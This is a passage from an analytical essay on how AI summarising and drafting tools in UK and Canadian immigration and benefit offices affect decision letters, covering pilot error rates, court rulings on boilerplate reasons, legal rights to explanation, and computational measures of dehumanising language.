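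The Home Office also compared the quality of decisions. Its reviewers upheld a similar proportion of sampled decisions from each group and traced none of the faults they found to the tool. This is reassuring about the summaries that passed inspection, but it doesn't show what happens when an unchecked summary reaches a caseworker.

The published evaluation did not measure how the summaries represent applicants. Its reviewers looked for inaccurate or missing information, which would catch some omissions but perhaps not a misleading emphasis. If the tool had summarised Faisal's asylum interview in Finland as "The applicant gave limited detail about the threatening letter", a specialist might well have accepted this as accurate, even though the interviewer never asked him for more.

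Comparing outcomes might not reveal such differences either. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, and acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test others properly. But Rickman's paired summaries show that a model can describe two groups differently, which counting grants and refusals would not reveal.

### What happened after the pilot

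The summariser went into operation on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, Norris had answered a parliamentary question about error rates with figures from the pilot, the only evidence available at the time.

Later figures are worse. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports figures the group obtained through information requests and questions from MPs. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed a first assessment. At a second stage, 30 of 56 failed. It is unclear how the two stages are related. Only 45 summaries failed the first, so the second wasn't just a recheck of those.

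Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 9%. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably lie between 17% and 28%. But the Home Office has not made clear how it picked the summaries or what counts as a failure. Specialists may have applied a stricter standard than in the pilot.

The drop in checking is probably more important. In the pilot, specialists read every summary and removed the bad ones. After the release, they checked about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, so nearly all the faulty summaries would have gone to caseworkers without a specialist seeing them. If the 22% fault rate were typical, that would be about 15,000 summaries.

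Caseworkers are then the main safeguard. They have to read the evidence, but Alsherif and Deen report that nobody requires them to check the generated text against it. A caseworker could read a 50-page transcript carefully and still not notice that the summary had left out the reason for a missing document, especially if the summary had already given them an idea of the case.

Norris mentions another check, in which quality reviewers ask whether officials considered all the documents an applicant submitted. An explanation given in an interview is not a submitted document, so this check is less useful for somebody in Ms Osei's position, who has only an explanation of why a document doesn't exist, than for somebody whose birth certificate the office overlooked.

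Applicants could spot some of these mistakes if they saw the summaries. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the Home Office does not tell them when it uses AI to summarise their case. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that applicants may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary of it. Omissions are more likely in the summary, and the applicant is the person best able to notice them. Illingworth also reconstructed the tool's unpublished instructions and ran them a hundred times to see how much the summaries changed. Outsiders can do this without access to anybody's file, but a reconstruction may behave differently from the real tool.

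Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool and doubts that it has made the system faster. Since April 2026, monthly asylum decisions have been about 42% lower than in the same period a year earlier, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. These figures don't show that the summaries slowed the work. Bot Mutiny reports that the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June, and an office with a shorter queue would probably make fewer decisions anyway.

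The borders inspectorate, which monitors the Home Office, is considering whether to examine the tools. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, which will need to cover a different model because OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4 in January 2027. Sources differ on whether the tools run on GPT-4 or the later GPT-4o, but the pilot's results would not automatically apply to a replacement for either.

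### The refusal of Kémy Adé

Kémy Adé has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing from the Sorbonne and works as a research fellow at McMaster University in Ontario. In late February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused her application for permanent residence because her duties did not match the work experience she had claimed. The refusal letter listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. She had done none of this work and had not mentioned any of it in her application.

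The Toronto Star broke the story in March. The fullest retelling is Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), though its title describes Adé, who is French, as Nigerian. The refusal letter carried a disclaimer about generative AI, which the Star believed was IRCC's first explicit mention of the technology in a refusal. According to the Star's account, quoted in haroldbasset's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the disclaimer stated that an officer had verified all the generated content and that IRCC had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision.

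When the story appeared, IRCC again said that a human officer had made the decision. Her lawyer, Luka Vukelic, believes that a model "hallucinated" the job description, and it may have done so when asked to summarise her duties. But a system could also have attached part of another applicant's file to hers, or an officer could have pasted in a passage from another case. The disclaimer establishes that somebody used generative AI while processing her application, but not that AI wrote the letter or even the sentence about control circuits. IRCC could settle this by disclosing the model's input and output.

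Whatever the cause, the officer's check failed. IRCC's reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because an official who decides alone can still rely on a false or incomplete summary.

The refusal's main fault was a false statement, so it is a poor example of objectification by omission, but it shows how much a specific reason helps the recipient. Adé could see at once that the job description had "nothing to do with me". Her lawyer asked IRCC to reconsider, and it reopened the file. If the letter had contained only a stock sentence, such as "Your duties do not correspond to the occupation claimed", she would have struggled to find the mistake and might have assumed that the officer had a reason for doubting her real work. In *When AI gets it wrong*, a Canadian lawyer's advice column, Powell (2026) therefore tells applicants to read how a refusal describes their duties.

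### What Canada had told the public

IRCC's earlier statements make her letter surprising. In November 2024, IRCC told Parliament that it did not use "any external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT" in support of decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024). *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (IRCC, 2026), a briefing note for the immigration minister dated about two weeks before the refusal, repeats that IRCC does not allow generative AI tools in support of decisions, this time without the word "external".

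In the same note, IRCC lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies it uses. New Canadian Media's *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada’s immigration fraud battle* reports that IRCC confirmed using AI and advanced analytics to generate summaries for officers.

These statements are compatible if a summary does not count as support for a decision. IRCC seems to use "support" for tools that approve, score or recommend. Most people would probably say that a summary supports the decision of an officer who reads it. The Home Office, in its asylum evaluation, describes its own summariser as an aid to decision-makers. An applicant who relied on IRCC's assurance would have had little reason to suspect that the officer judging her work might have read a model's summary of it.

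In early 2026, IRCC gave its staff a general-purpose chatbot, IRCC Assistant, to help with writing, editing, summarising and analysis. The department says the chatbot does not replace professional judgement. But an officer could paste in rough notes and ask for a polished refusal, which would make the chatbot a drafting system even though it was not bought as one. A list of the office's specialised tools wouldn't reveal this, so an auditor would have to ask officials which tools they use.

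Canada has also started to give applicants more of the officer's reasoning. Since 29 July 2025, it has sent officers' decision notes with most refusals of temporary residence (IRCC, *Explaining application refusals*, 2025). It extended this to most permanent residence applications on 26 May 2026, three months after Adé's first refusal.

Applicants who can read their case notes have better standing because they can answer what the notes say. An officer's shorthand may be clear to a colleague but sound brusque to the applicant. Officers who know that applicants will read their notes may write more cautiously, and may even ask a chatbot to make the notes sound better.

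IRCC may remove parts of the notes to protect private or sensitive information. It advises people who go to the Federal Court to say they have not received reasons, even if they have a note, so that the Court can request the complete reasons. The practice also excludes humanitarian and compassionate applications, which depend especially heavily on what applicants say about their own lives.

Another IRCC tool, Chinook, helps officers organise files and prepare reasons (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*). IRCC says Chinook contains no AI. The court rulings on it belong with the law on boilerplate.

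### Sources that nobody can find

Two other immigration cases from 2026 involve material that does not seem to exist. In the first, a Moroccan woman told the Home Office that her husband would kill her if she returned with her child. She described a forced child marriage, rape and years of abuse. According to The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use*, officials refused her claim based on a July 2021 government note on protection for women in Morocco, which an Upper Tribunal judge could not find.

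WIRED, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, reported that the judge accused the Home Office of citing a document that AI had hallucinated, but did not report whether either asylum tool was involved. Asylum Policy Search, the department's other tool, is an obvious possible source because it finds and summarises country information. It saved caseworkers in its pilot an average of 37 minutes per case, and the Home Office gave it to all caseworkers in July 2025. But the reference in the refusal may instead have come from an ordinary chatbot or from a person who misremembered a title. The Home Office had stopped testing the search tool by August 2026, according to Electronic Immigration Network, so the department's routine checks would not catch an invented reference.

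In the second case, a Canadian adjudicator cited a "phantom" authority when removing the refugee status of a man who had lived in the country since 2016. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that a Federal Court judge thought the error undermined the decision. Language models are known for inventing citations, but people also copy them wrongly, so the phantom citation alone does not prove that a model wrote any part of the decision.

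An invented source harms a person's standing in a way that an ordinary factual mistake does not, because nobody can dispute the contents of a report that doesn't exist. The woman's lawyers could have challenged a real but flawed report on Morocco by showing that it was out of date or concerned other women. With an invented one, they could only search for it and hope that a judge would also fail to find it.

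### Labels, scores and replies to enquiries

Child-welfare agencies are an attractive place to try language models because they have large collections of case notes. Moon and colleagues worked with a Canadian agency that worried it was staying involved with some families longer than necessary. They used Llama 3.1 to find notes that contained information about a family's agreed goals, and labelled the same notes by hand to check the model. They ran the model on local computers because the notes were sensitive. They also used BERTopic, a program that groups texts by subject, to compare the goals in the plans with the work recorded in the notes.

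The tools could help caseworkers notice progress or gaps. They failed in cases that depended on the discretionary judgement social workers learn in training, which is where the workers most wanted help. The models didn't write notes, so the study isn't direct evidence about drafting. But labels can affect which parts of a record people read. Suppose a father's goal is to attend an anger management course, and a caseworker writes that his bus route has closed. A model might label the note irrelevant to the goal, and a busy supervisor would then see only that he had stopped attending.

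Most AI that American states are adopting for benefits is further from drafting than this. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* mentions chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid (the public health insurance scheme), a planned Florida system to check eligibility for food assistance, and a New Hampshire project with Google to simplify unemployment applications. In Canada, IRCC uses automated systems to approve straightforward parts of some applications and to sort the rest for officers.

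Such systems can do serious harm without producing any prose. The lawyer Kevin De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut the hours of home care for thousands of people. He told Axios that for more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. Those people lost standing too, and rewording their letters would not have helped, because an office that doesn't understand its own decision cannot give reasons for it.

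The Correspondence Drafter writes letters only in reply to general enquiries. The Department for Education receives about 1,000 of these a month and expects the tool to handle 800, cutting the drafting time from about 30 minutes to one minute. When the briefing packs don't cover a question, the tool should answer that the information is not available.

The department tested it by comparing its answers with expected ones. This method works much better for questions about school admissions, which have the same correct answer for everybody, than it would for benefit decisions, where the right answer depends on what each claimant said.

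An office could also use a model only to make its existing letters plainer. This looks like the safest use because an official has already made the decision, but rewording can make that decision sound more settled. Given Letter A, the model might write "We have stopped your housing benefit because we did not get the papers we needed." That sentence is shorter and friendlier, and more claimants would probably understand it. But it also turns "It was determined that the required evidence was not received" into a plain statement of cause.

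## What courts say about boilerplate reasons

When somebody challenges an official decision, judges mostly ask whether the office explained it and dealt with that person's case. They seldom object to a cold tone. They might well find Letter D lawful because it answers Ms Osei's explanation, and send the more sympathetic Letter C back to the office.

Ms Osei needs reasons to decide whether an appeal is worth her time and what to argue. A judge who can't see why an official did something can't tell whether it was legal. Writing reasons down is also supposed to discipline the official, who may discover while writing that there is no good reason, but that benefit is lost if software does the writing.

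Canadian judges have had many chances to discuss standard wording, because visa officers refuse applicants in nearly identical sentences and some applicants challenge their refusals in the Federal Court.

### The Vavilov standard

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to Russian spies posing as Canadians, and he grew up believing he was Canadian. In 2014 the registrar of citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate after concluding that an exception for the children of foreign governments' employees applied to him. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada found that conclusion unreasonable and used the case to restate how courts should review official decisions. The Court's plain-language summary, *Case Law in Brief* (2019), gives a letter from a benefits agency as an example of such a decision.

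Under the Vavilov standard, a decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible. Roughly, the result has to follow from the law and the facts, and a reader has to be able to see how the official reached it and understand the reasoning. Judges don't normally reweigh the evidence, and they accept reasonable results that they would not have reached themselves. The person challenging the decision must show a flaw serious enough to matter. Even then, the court usually sends the case back, and a second official may refuse it again with better reasons.

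The Supreme Court also described reasons as the main way for decision-makers to show that they have listened. This is close to what Darwall's account of standing would require, though a court usually has only what the official wrote to judge it by. The Court added that reasons must reflect the stakes when a decision has severe consequences for the person affected. Most of the rulings below concern visas and permits, where judges expect only brief reasons, so they may understate what a Canadian office owes someone who is about to lose her rent money.

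### A spreadsheet with ready-made reasons

Several of these rulings involve Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that IRCC developed in 2018 to handle growing numbers of temporary residence applications. Justice Battista described how it works in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). One module displays an applicant's details, such as age and marital status, in columns, and the officer can open the application documents at the same time. Another offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt.

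IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) states that Chinook uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. IRCC also maintains that officers who use Chinook review applications just as thoroughly, but the only test result in the document is an efficiency gain of 18% to 30%. An officer can quickly select a ready-made sentence without having read the application.

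The rulings are still useful for thinking about language models, because in both situations software supplies the wording and a judge has to decide whether an official considered the case.

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, wanted a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators in British Columbia. The officer who refused him objected that his plan projected profits of over $540,000 in the first year without any evidence of clients and made no allowance for warehouse space. Haghshenas argued that an AI tool, Chinook, had produced the decision. In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled the officer's material but dismissed the case. He reasoned that an officer had made the decision, that the court had to decide whether it was reasonable, and that focusing on the tool would "elevate process over substance".

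If IRCC's description is accurate, Brown was wrong to call Chinook AI, but the argument would apply equally to a language model. The case was also an easy one for that argument, because the officer had gone through the business plan in some detail. Karas and Asadi point out that the ruling doesn't protect a tool from scrutiny. An applicant has to connect the tool to a particular error, such as evidence that the officer missed. In *Raja*, another 2023 case they describe, the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had caused any omission, and he lost.

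### Stock sentences that pass and fail

Farshid Safarian, an Iranian engineer, wanted to study for an MBA in Canada. The officer's notes described him as "single, mobile, not well established" and consisted largely of sentences that judges see repeatedly in refusals like his. In *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), it appeared to Justice Grammond that Chinook had generated them. He did not object to boilerplate in itself, and accepted that the same sentence might be reasonable in one case and unreasonable in another, but the court had to be satisfied that the officer had considered the facts of this case.

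Grammond set the refusal aside because its reasoning was illogical. The officer doubted the value of the degree partly because Safarian had held the same job for seven years and because his employer's letter promised a promotion without mentioning a pay rise. The description of him as single and mobile reads like an inventory entry, but Grammond quoted it without comment.

Five days later, Grammond decided *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), in which boilerplate had replaced an explanation, as it does in Ms Osei's letter. Kimia Khosravi had left engineering for tourism and planned to build a hotel on her family's land in northern Iran. She applied to take a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management. The officer replied in three stock sentences that she had already studied at a higher level, that the course seemed redundant and that it was not worth the cost.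 Grammond suspected that the officer had ticked boxes matching a few facts and missed the point of her application. He said the officer needed to explain, "perhaps in one sentence", why the course was redundant for somebody with her background.

Grammond did not know whether Chinook had caused the problem, but he warned that if a tool gives an officer "a truncated vision of the application", the decision may well be unreasonable. A summary that reduces Ms Osei's call to "Claimant has not provided payslip" would give an officer that kind of truncated vision.

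*Ilyas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025) concerned an even barer refusal. Imran Ilyas wanted to visit Canada to explore setting up an education business, and the officer's only explanation was that this purpose was "insufficiently substantiated". Justice Thorne set the decision aside because nobody could tell why the officer thought so. The government's lawyer suggested that Ilyas should have supplied an itinerary or something similar. Thorne agreed that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it, but refused to add it after the fact. Grammond had likewise rejected a reason that the government's lawyer offered at the hearing, drawn from Safarian's file.

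Ilyas suspected that Chinook had decided his case alone because three entries in his file had the same timestamp, 4:47:48 pm. Thorne found no evidence of this. The grammar of the notes would not have helped anyone tell whether Chinook had acted alone, since three of their four sentences use "I", including "I have reviewed the application".

Courts can uphold a refusal even when the reasons are very short. Mohammadmahdi Shaterhosseini applied to visit his partner and children in Vancouver. An officer refused him on the ground that he had significant family ties in Canada and none outside it, although he had listed his parents and four siblings in Iran and written that his ties there were strong. In *Shaterhosseini v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2026), Justice Ngo nevertheless upheld the refusal, including its short boilerplate notes. An officer could reasonably think that a man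 whose partner and children live in Canada has less reason to leave, and Shaterhosseini had not identified any further evidence that the officer had overlooked.

Shaterhosseini's case differs only slightly from Ilyas's. The reasoning in Shaterhosseini's refusal is thin, but a reader can follow it, whereas the officer gave Ilyas only a conclusion. Shaterhosseini may still wonder whether anybody noticed his parents and siblings on the form. Courts presume that officers have considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise.

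### Details without an answer

The refusal in *Mehrara* was more personal than most of these. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had applied to study management in Canada and bring her son. In the notes, the officer mentioned her age, self-employment and work in workshop management, and that her son would travel with her but her husband would not. The officer also wrote in the first person, saying "I fail to see" how the course fitted her career.

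The applicant had explained that the pandemic had stopped her production business and that she wanted to study to gain the skills to build a new one. Battista held that the officer had to explain why that evidence was unconvincing. The officer also seemed to see a contradiction between being self-employed and wanting to study, but never described it. Battista set the refusal aside even though the notes contained plenty of facts about her.

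Mehrara had also asked for the material that Chinook produced in her case, which IRCC deletes every day. Battista decided that the court didn't need it, because the mismatch between her evidence and the officer's reasons was already plain. But he warned that this systematic deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the missing material might matter in other cases, especially where the software had flagged a risk.

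Battista relied partly on his finding that Chinook, at least in its current version, does not rework or characterise the evidence. A language model that summarises an interview does both, so a court could well decide that it needs to see the summary. An office that had deleted the summary would be in a weaker position than IRCC was in this case.

For now, applicants can learn little about such tools by going to court. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of the ruling on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, concludes that opponents of the technology should turn to access-to-information requests and changes in legislation. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, calls this a black box problem because applicants must show how a tool affected their case but often cannot get the information to do so. Applicants have had more success challenging specific gaps in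 the officer's reasons, which they can do without knowing how the gaps arose.

### A quotation from no known judgment

The refugee ruling with a "phantom" citation shows how little a court may learn about where an error came from. In *Horvath v. Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026, the government wanted to remove a man's refugee status because a Hungarian court had convicted him of harassing a former partner. He replied that his former police force had invented the charges. The case depended partly on whether harassment is a "serious" crime under the Refugee Convention. The adjudicator settled this by quoting a Federal Court judgment as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it is.

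The adjudicator had quoted a non-existent judgment on the central question, so Justice Grant sent the case back. According to Mach, Grant would not have worried about a forgotten reference or an accurate paraphrase of real case law.

Nobody has established that AI produced the quotation. Grant found it "completely unclear" how it came about, and neither side raised the use of AI. The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doesn't believe AI was involved and blames carelessness with a large amount of case law the government had supplied. The refugee board tells its members not to use AI when writing decisions, but that doesn't establish whether this member used it in 2024.

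Judges make similar mistakes, although an inaccurate citation is less serious than an invented judgment. In August 2026, Mach reported in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* that the court's chief justice had promised to review the cases the audit flagged.

### Notices that people can use

American courts have judged unexplained benefit decisions under the constitutional right to due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Officials also had to tell recipients the reasons in advance, and whoever decided the case had to state the reasons and the evidence for the decision. New York City had let recipients object in writing, but the Court thought most of them could not write well enough for this to be fair. It also thought caseworkers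 could not be relied on to present the recipient's side, since they had usually gathered the facts against her. A summariser that condenses Ms Osei's call raises a similar worry, because the official gets her side second-hand.

The *Goldberg* judges saw nothing wrong with the wording of the city's notices. In *Chianne D. v. Harris* (2026), a class action by people who had lost Medicaid, federal judge Marcia Morales Howard was much more critical of Florida's standard notices. *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), written for an organisation that helped bring the case, quotes her finding that the notices "border on the incomprehensible". The dispute was not about language models.

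Washington County News (2026) reports that Howard found recipients could not tell from the notices whether the state had made a mistake. Mistakes are inevitable in such a large programme, so some eligible people would lose their health cover without knowing that they had grounds to object. Bloomberg Government's *Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate* (2026) reports that she ordered the state to give more specific information about its income calculations and eligibility standards. The National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida* adds that an appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026. Florida must now explain whose cover will end and why before ending anyone's cover because of income.

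This approach fits decision letters better than the Canadian one in one respect. Howard considered what a poor parent could do with the notice that arrived in the post. A Canadian judge reads an officer's notes, which the applicant may have had to request, mainly to see whether the officer reasoned properly. Letter A would probably fail Howard's test because it doesn't identify the missing evidence. But a notice could pass by giving the correct income figure and the legal limit, even if it didn't respond to anything the recipient had told the office.

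### Rights to know about the tool

British claimants have some protection beyond their right to written reasons. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, explains that the Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make decisions but assumes a human is responsible for operating them. In practice, a claimant who appeals to a tribunal gets a fresh decision about her entitlement, so the tribunal can restore Ms Osei's benefit without considering whether the office listened to her.

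In asylum cases, the sharpest legal argument so far comes from an opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson on the Home Office's interview summariser and policy search tool. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they stress that both tools write new text for the official to consider instead of just organising existing text. Battista's reason for treating Chinook as harmless therefore doesn't apply to these tools.

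The barristers conclude that fairness gives applicants a right to know that the Home Office is using AI and to see the summaries. They also warn that officials who rely on a summary may overlook relevant evidence or base a decision on a mistake of fact, and either could make the decision unlawful. In their view, the Home Office may also have failed in its duty to find out enough about the tools' accuracy and bias before using them.

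This is an opinion, not a ruling, and Open Rights Group, which opposes the summariser, commissioned it. The Home Office could answer that its officials must read all the evidence anyway. But its case for keeping the summaries secret is weaker than the one IRCC made about working notes, because the summaries restate the applicant's testimony rather than record an official's own thoughts.

European Union law formally requires more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a cheap contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had actually used the data, and that a mathematical formula was not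 enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. For Ms Osei, that could mean learning whether a bank statement would have saved her benefit.

The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions taken solely by automated means, and an office will argue that an official who approves a draft has made the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as itself a decision when a lender relied on it heavily. A recipient could try the same argument about a draft ruling that recommends an outcome. The argument would be harder to make about a summary, because it doesn't recommend an outcome.

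Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask the office for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems for assessing eligibility for public benefits and for helping to examine asylum claims. But the Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and an office could claim this exemption for a summariser.

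Under the 2024 text of the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for those on this list. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the delay would not by itself change its date. But the delayed rules include the definition of a high-risk system, so the right would be hard to use until they apply.

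### When mentioning a fact costs nothing

None of these rules deals well with a letter that a fluent model could easily produce:

> Letter E (invented)
>
> Dear Ms Osei, We have stopped your housing benefit from 3 March. We considered your call of 10 February, when you explained that your employer had closed and could not send the payslip. We also considered our request for a bank statement. Having weighed all of this carefully, we concluded that you had not shown you were entitled. You can appeal within 28 days.

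Letter E contains every fact that Letter B does and is polite throughout, but it doesn't explain how those facts led to the result. She can dispute the explanation in Letter B, whereas Letter E leaves her to guess whether the office disbelieved her, or believed her and thought the closure irrelevant. A judge who followed *Mehrara* closely should notice the gap, but a busy judge might take the details as a sign that the office had paid attention to her case.

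Until recently, an officer who wrote a sentence about Khosravi's hotel would almost certainly have read about it, so the absence of one was good evidence that the officer had not considered her plan. Battista relied on the same idea when he wrote that the "presence or absence of an analysis" in the reasons is enough to establish whether an official considered the evidence. A model can now write that analysis from the file while the official reads nothing. A missing analysis is still a bad sign, but including one is now much weaker evidence that the official considered the applicant's case.

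A better prompt could even produce the missing link. If asked to justify stopping the benefit, a model might write that the office did not accept Ms Osei's explanation because she had sent no bank statement. This would help her, because she can challenge a stated reason no matter who wrote it, just as Kémy Adé could when IRCC's refusal listed a job she had never done. But the official may have had a different reason, or no reason at all.

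Grammond and Thorne both refused to accept reasons that lawyers supplied after the decision. A drafting system can write reasons after the official has decided but before the office sends the letter, and a judge who sees only the letter could not tell that this had happened. The instructions, the model's draft and the official's edits might show whether the decision or the reasons came first, if the office has kept them.

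## Automated measures of dehumanising language and what they miss

Judges see only the few letters that somebody challenges. A large benefit office sends far more letters than any auditor could read, so a program that picked out the worst ones would be useful. Computer scientists have built many measures of dehumanising language, but tested them on tweets, forum posts, film subtitles, newspapers and political speeches. Nobody appears to have published a test on decision letters.

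The first three letters to Ms Osei give a rough idea of what such a test would find. Letter A is impersonal and leaves out her explanation, Letter B answers it, and Letter C offers sympathy but gives no reason. A good measure would flag A and C but not B. Most of the measures below would flag none of the letters, the grammatical ones would flag only A, and only one would flag C.

### Insults and word lists

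The simplest measure uses software to count how often words from a list of insults, slurs and animal names appear in a text. Letters A, B and C contain none, so all three score zero.

A hate-speech classifier is more flexible. Its developers give it thousands of posts that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, and it learns which patterns of words go with each label. *Beyond the Explicit* (Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues, 2025) tested three such classifiers, including Perspective, which scores text for toxicity. They did reasonably well on openly hostile comparisons, such as a post calling a nationality a virus, but tended to miss jokes like "My dogs are Republicans too, when one barks for no reason they all bark", which contains no rude word. Letter A contains even fewer cues for a classifier, because it doesn't compare Ms Osei to anything.

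These tools could also raise false alarms in asylum work. If an official accurately records an applicant's testimony that a militia called him a cockroach, a word list would flag the note. Better classifiers have some of the same trouble. Assenmacher and colleagues found that even models trained on their own data struggled with posts that repeat an insulting stereotype in order to reject it. If an office graded notes with such a tool, its officials might learn to leave out details of the persecution applicants describe.

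### The company that words keep

Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, tried to measure dehumanising language that is subtler than abuse. They took four components of dehumanisation from psychology and looked for signs of each in *New York Times* coverage of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people from 1986 to 2015.

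The first component is negative evaluation. The researchers used a list of 20,000 words that people had rated from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant), and averaged the ratings in each paragraph that mentioned the group. A paragraph with unpleasant words may still be sympathetic to the group, so they added a list of 900 verbs with scores for the writer's likely attitude to whoever does the action and whoever undergoes it. "Attack", for example, scores −0.6 for the attacker and 0.23 for the victim.

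They measured denial of agency mainly with another list of verbs, which is relevant enough to decision letters to need separate discussion below.

The other two components are moral disgust and comparison with vermin. Newspapers rarely call people rats, so the researchers measured indirect association with word embeddings. A program called word2vec goes through the whole archive and gives every word a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

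> cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues averaged the vectors of "vermin", "rats", "cockroaches" and a few similar words, giving more weight to the more common ones, and measured how close each name for the group was to that average. They did the same for disgust, using more than thirty words and word stems, such as "sin" and "pervert".

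The newspaper's descriptions grew more humanising over the thirty years, but its use of the word "homosexual" grew more dehumanising. By 2015 the word's nearest neighbours included "pedophilia" and "abhorrent", while those of "gay" included "marriage", "couples" and "equality". A reader of any single article would probably not have noticed this change.

A benefit office could apply a similar method to its archive of case notes. If "claimant" were close to "failed" and "overpayment" but far from "explained", managers would learn something about how their staff write. They might also compare "claimant" with "customer". However, the method produces one vector for each word across the whole archive, so it can't score an individual letter. It also has nothing to measure in Letter A, which contains no word for Ms Osei.

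The word ratings also need checking because they reflect the opinions of the people who made them. In the pleasantness list, "gay" scored 0.388 and "heterosexual" 0.561, and Mendelsohn and colleagues had to remove such terms before scoring the newspaper. An office should check the scores for "refugee" and "disability" before it trusts a similar list. "Benefit", "award" and "appeal" are pleasant words outside an office and could make a refusal look kind. Word2vec has a related problem because it gives each spelling a single vector, even if the word has several meanings. The researchers left "mouse" out of their vermin list because the word usually meant something else.

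Comparisons between groups can also miss bad treatment that every group receives, as Rickman's test for gender bias could. In *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse*, Baes, Raszewski and colleagues (2026) studied forums for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Users wrote about both women and men in negative and dehumanising ways, and no single measure showed a reliable difference between the two.

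### Trained classifiers and their scores

Researchers usually report how well a classifier works with two figures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are dehumanising, and recall is the share of dehumanising texts that the classifier flags. F1 combines them:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024) made an early attempt in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, training HateBERT, a small language model for detecting abuse, on passages from film subtitles and political forums. About a third of its alarms were false (precision 0.65), and it missed nearly half of the dehumanising passages (recall 0.55), for an F1 of 0.59. A cruder method based on pleasantness ratings found 75% of the dehumanising passages, but three quarters of its alarms were false.

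The examples behind those figures have little to do with decision letters. Two people labelled 918 passages and agreed that 55 were dehumanising. Going by the paper's percentages, 23 of these were animal metaphors, only six denied someone's agency and five objectified someone. Engelmann and colleagues also counted comparing people to objects as dehumanising only where the writer meant harm, which would exclude comparisons an official makes out of habit.

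Assenmacher and colleagues got much better results. They paid people to label 16,000 English and German posts from Twitter and Reddit, using Haslam's distinction between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanisation and dividing each into explicit and implicit forms. Their best model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on these posts, reached an average F1 of 0.774 across the four English categories. A version about a ninth of the size reached 0.76, so an office could run a nearly equivalent model cheaply on its own computers.

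The implicit mechanistic category covers posts that portray people as passive, interchangeable, cold, rigid or superficial. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored an F1 of 0.72 on it without any labelled examples. Letter A resembles this description but doesn't fit the category, which concerns what a writer says about people. In one of the guide's examples, the writer states that there is nothing unique about Mexicans and that nobody would notice if others replaced them. The writer of Letter A makes no such claim about Ms Osei, but sends her a letter that would suit anybody.

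The researchers kept only posts that named a group or used a word such as "they" or "those", and then searched for ones resembling statements like "[group] are childish in their decision making". A text that omits the person was unlikely to be included, so a model trained on these posts has had little chance to learn what such a text looks like.

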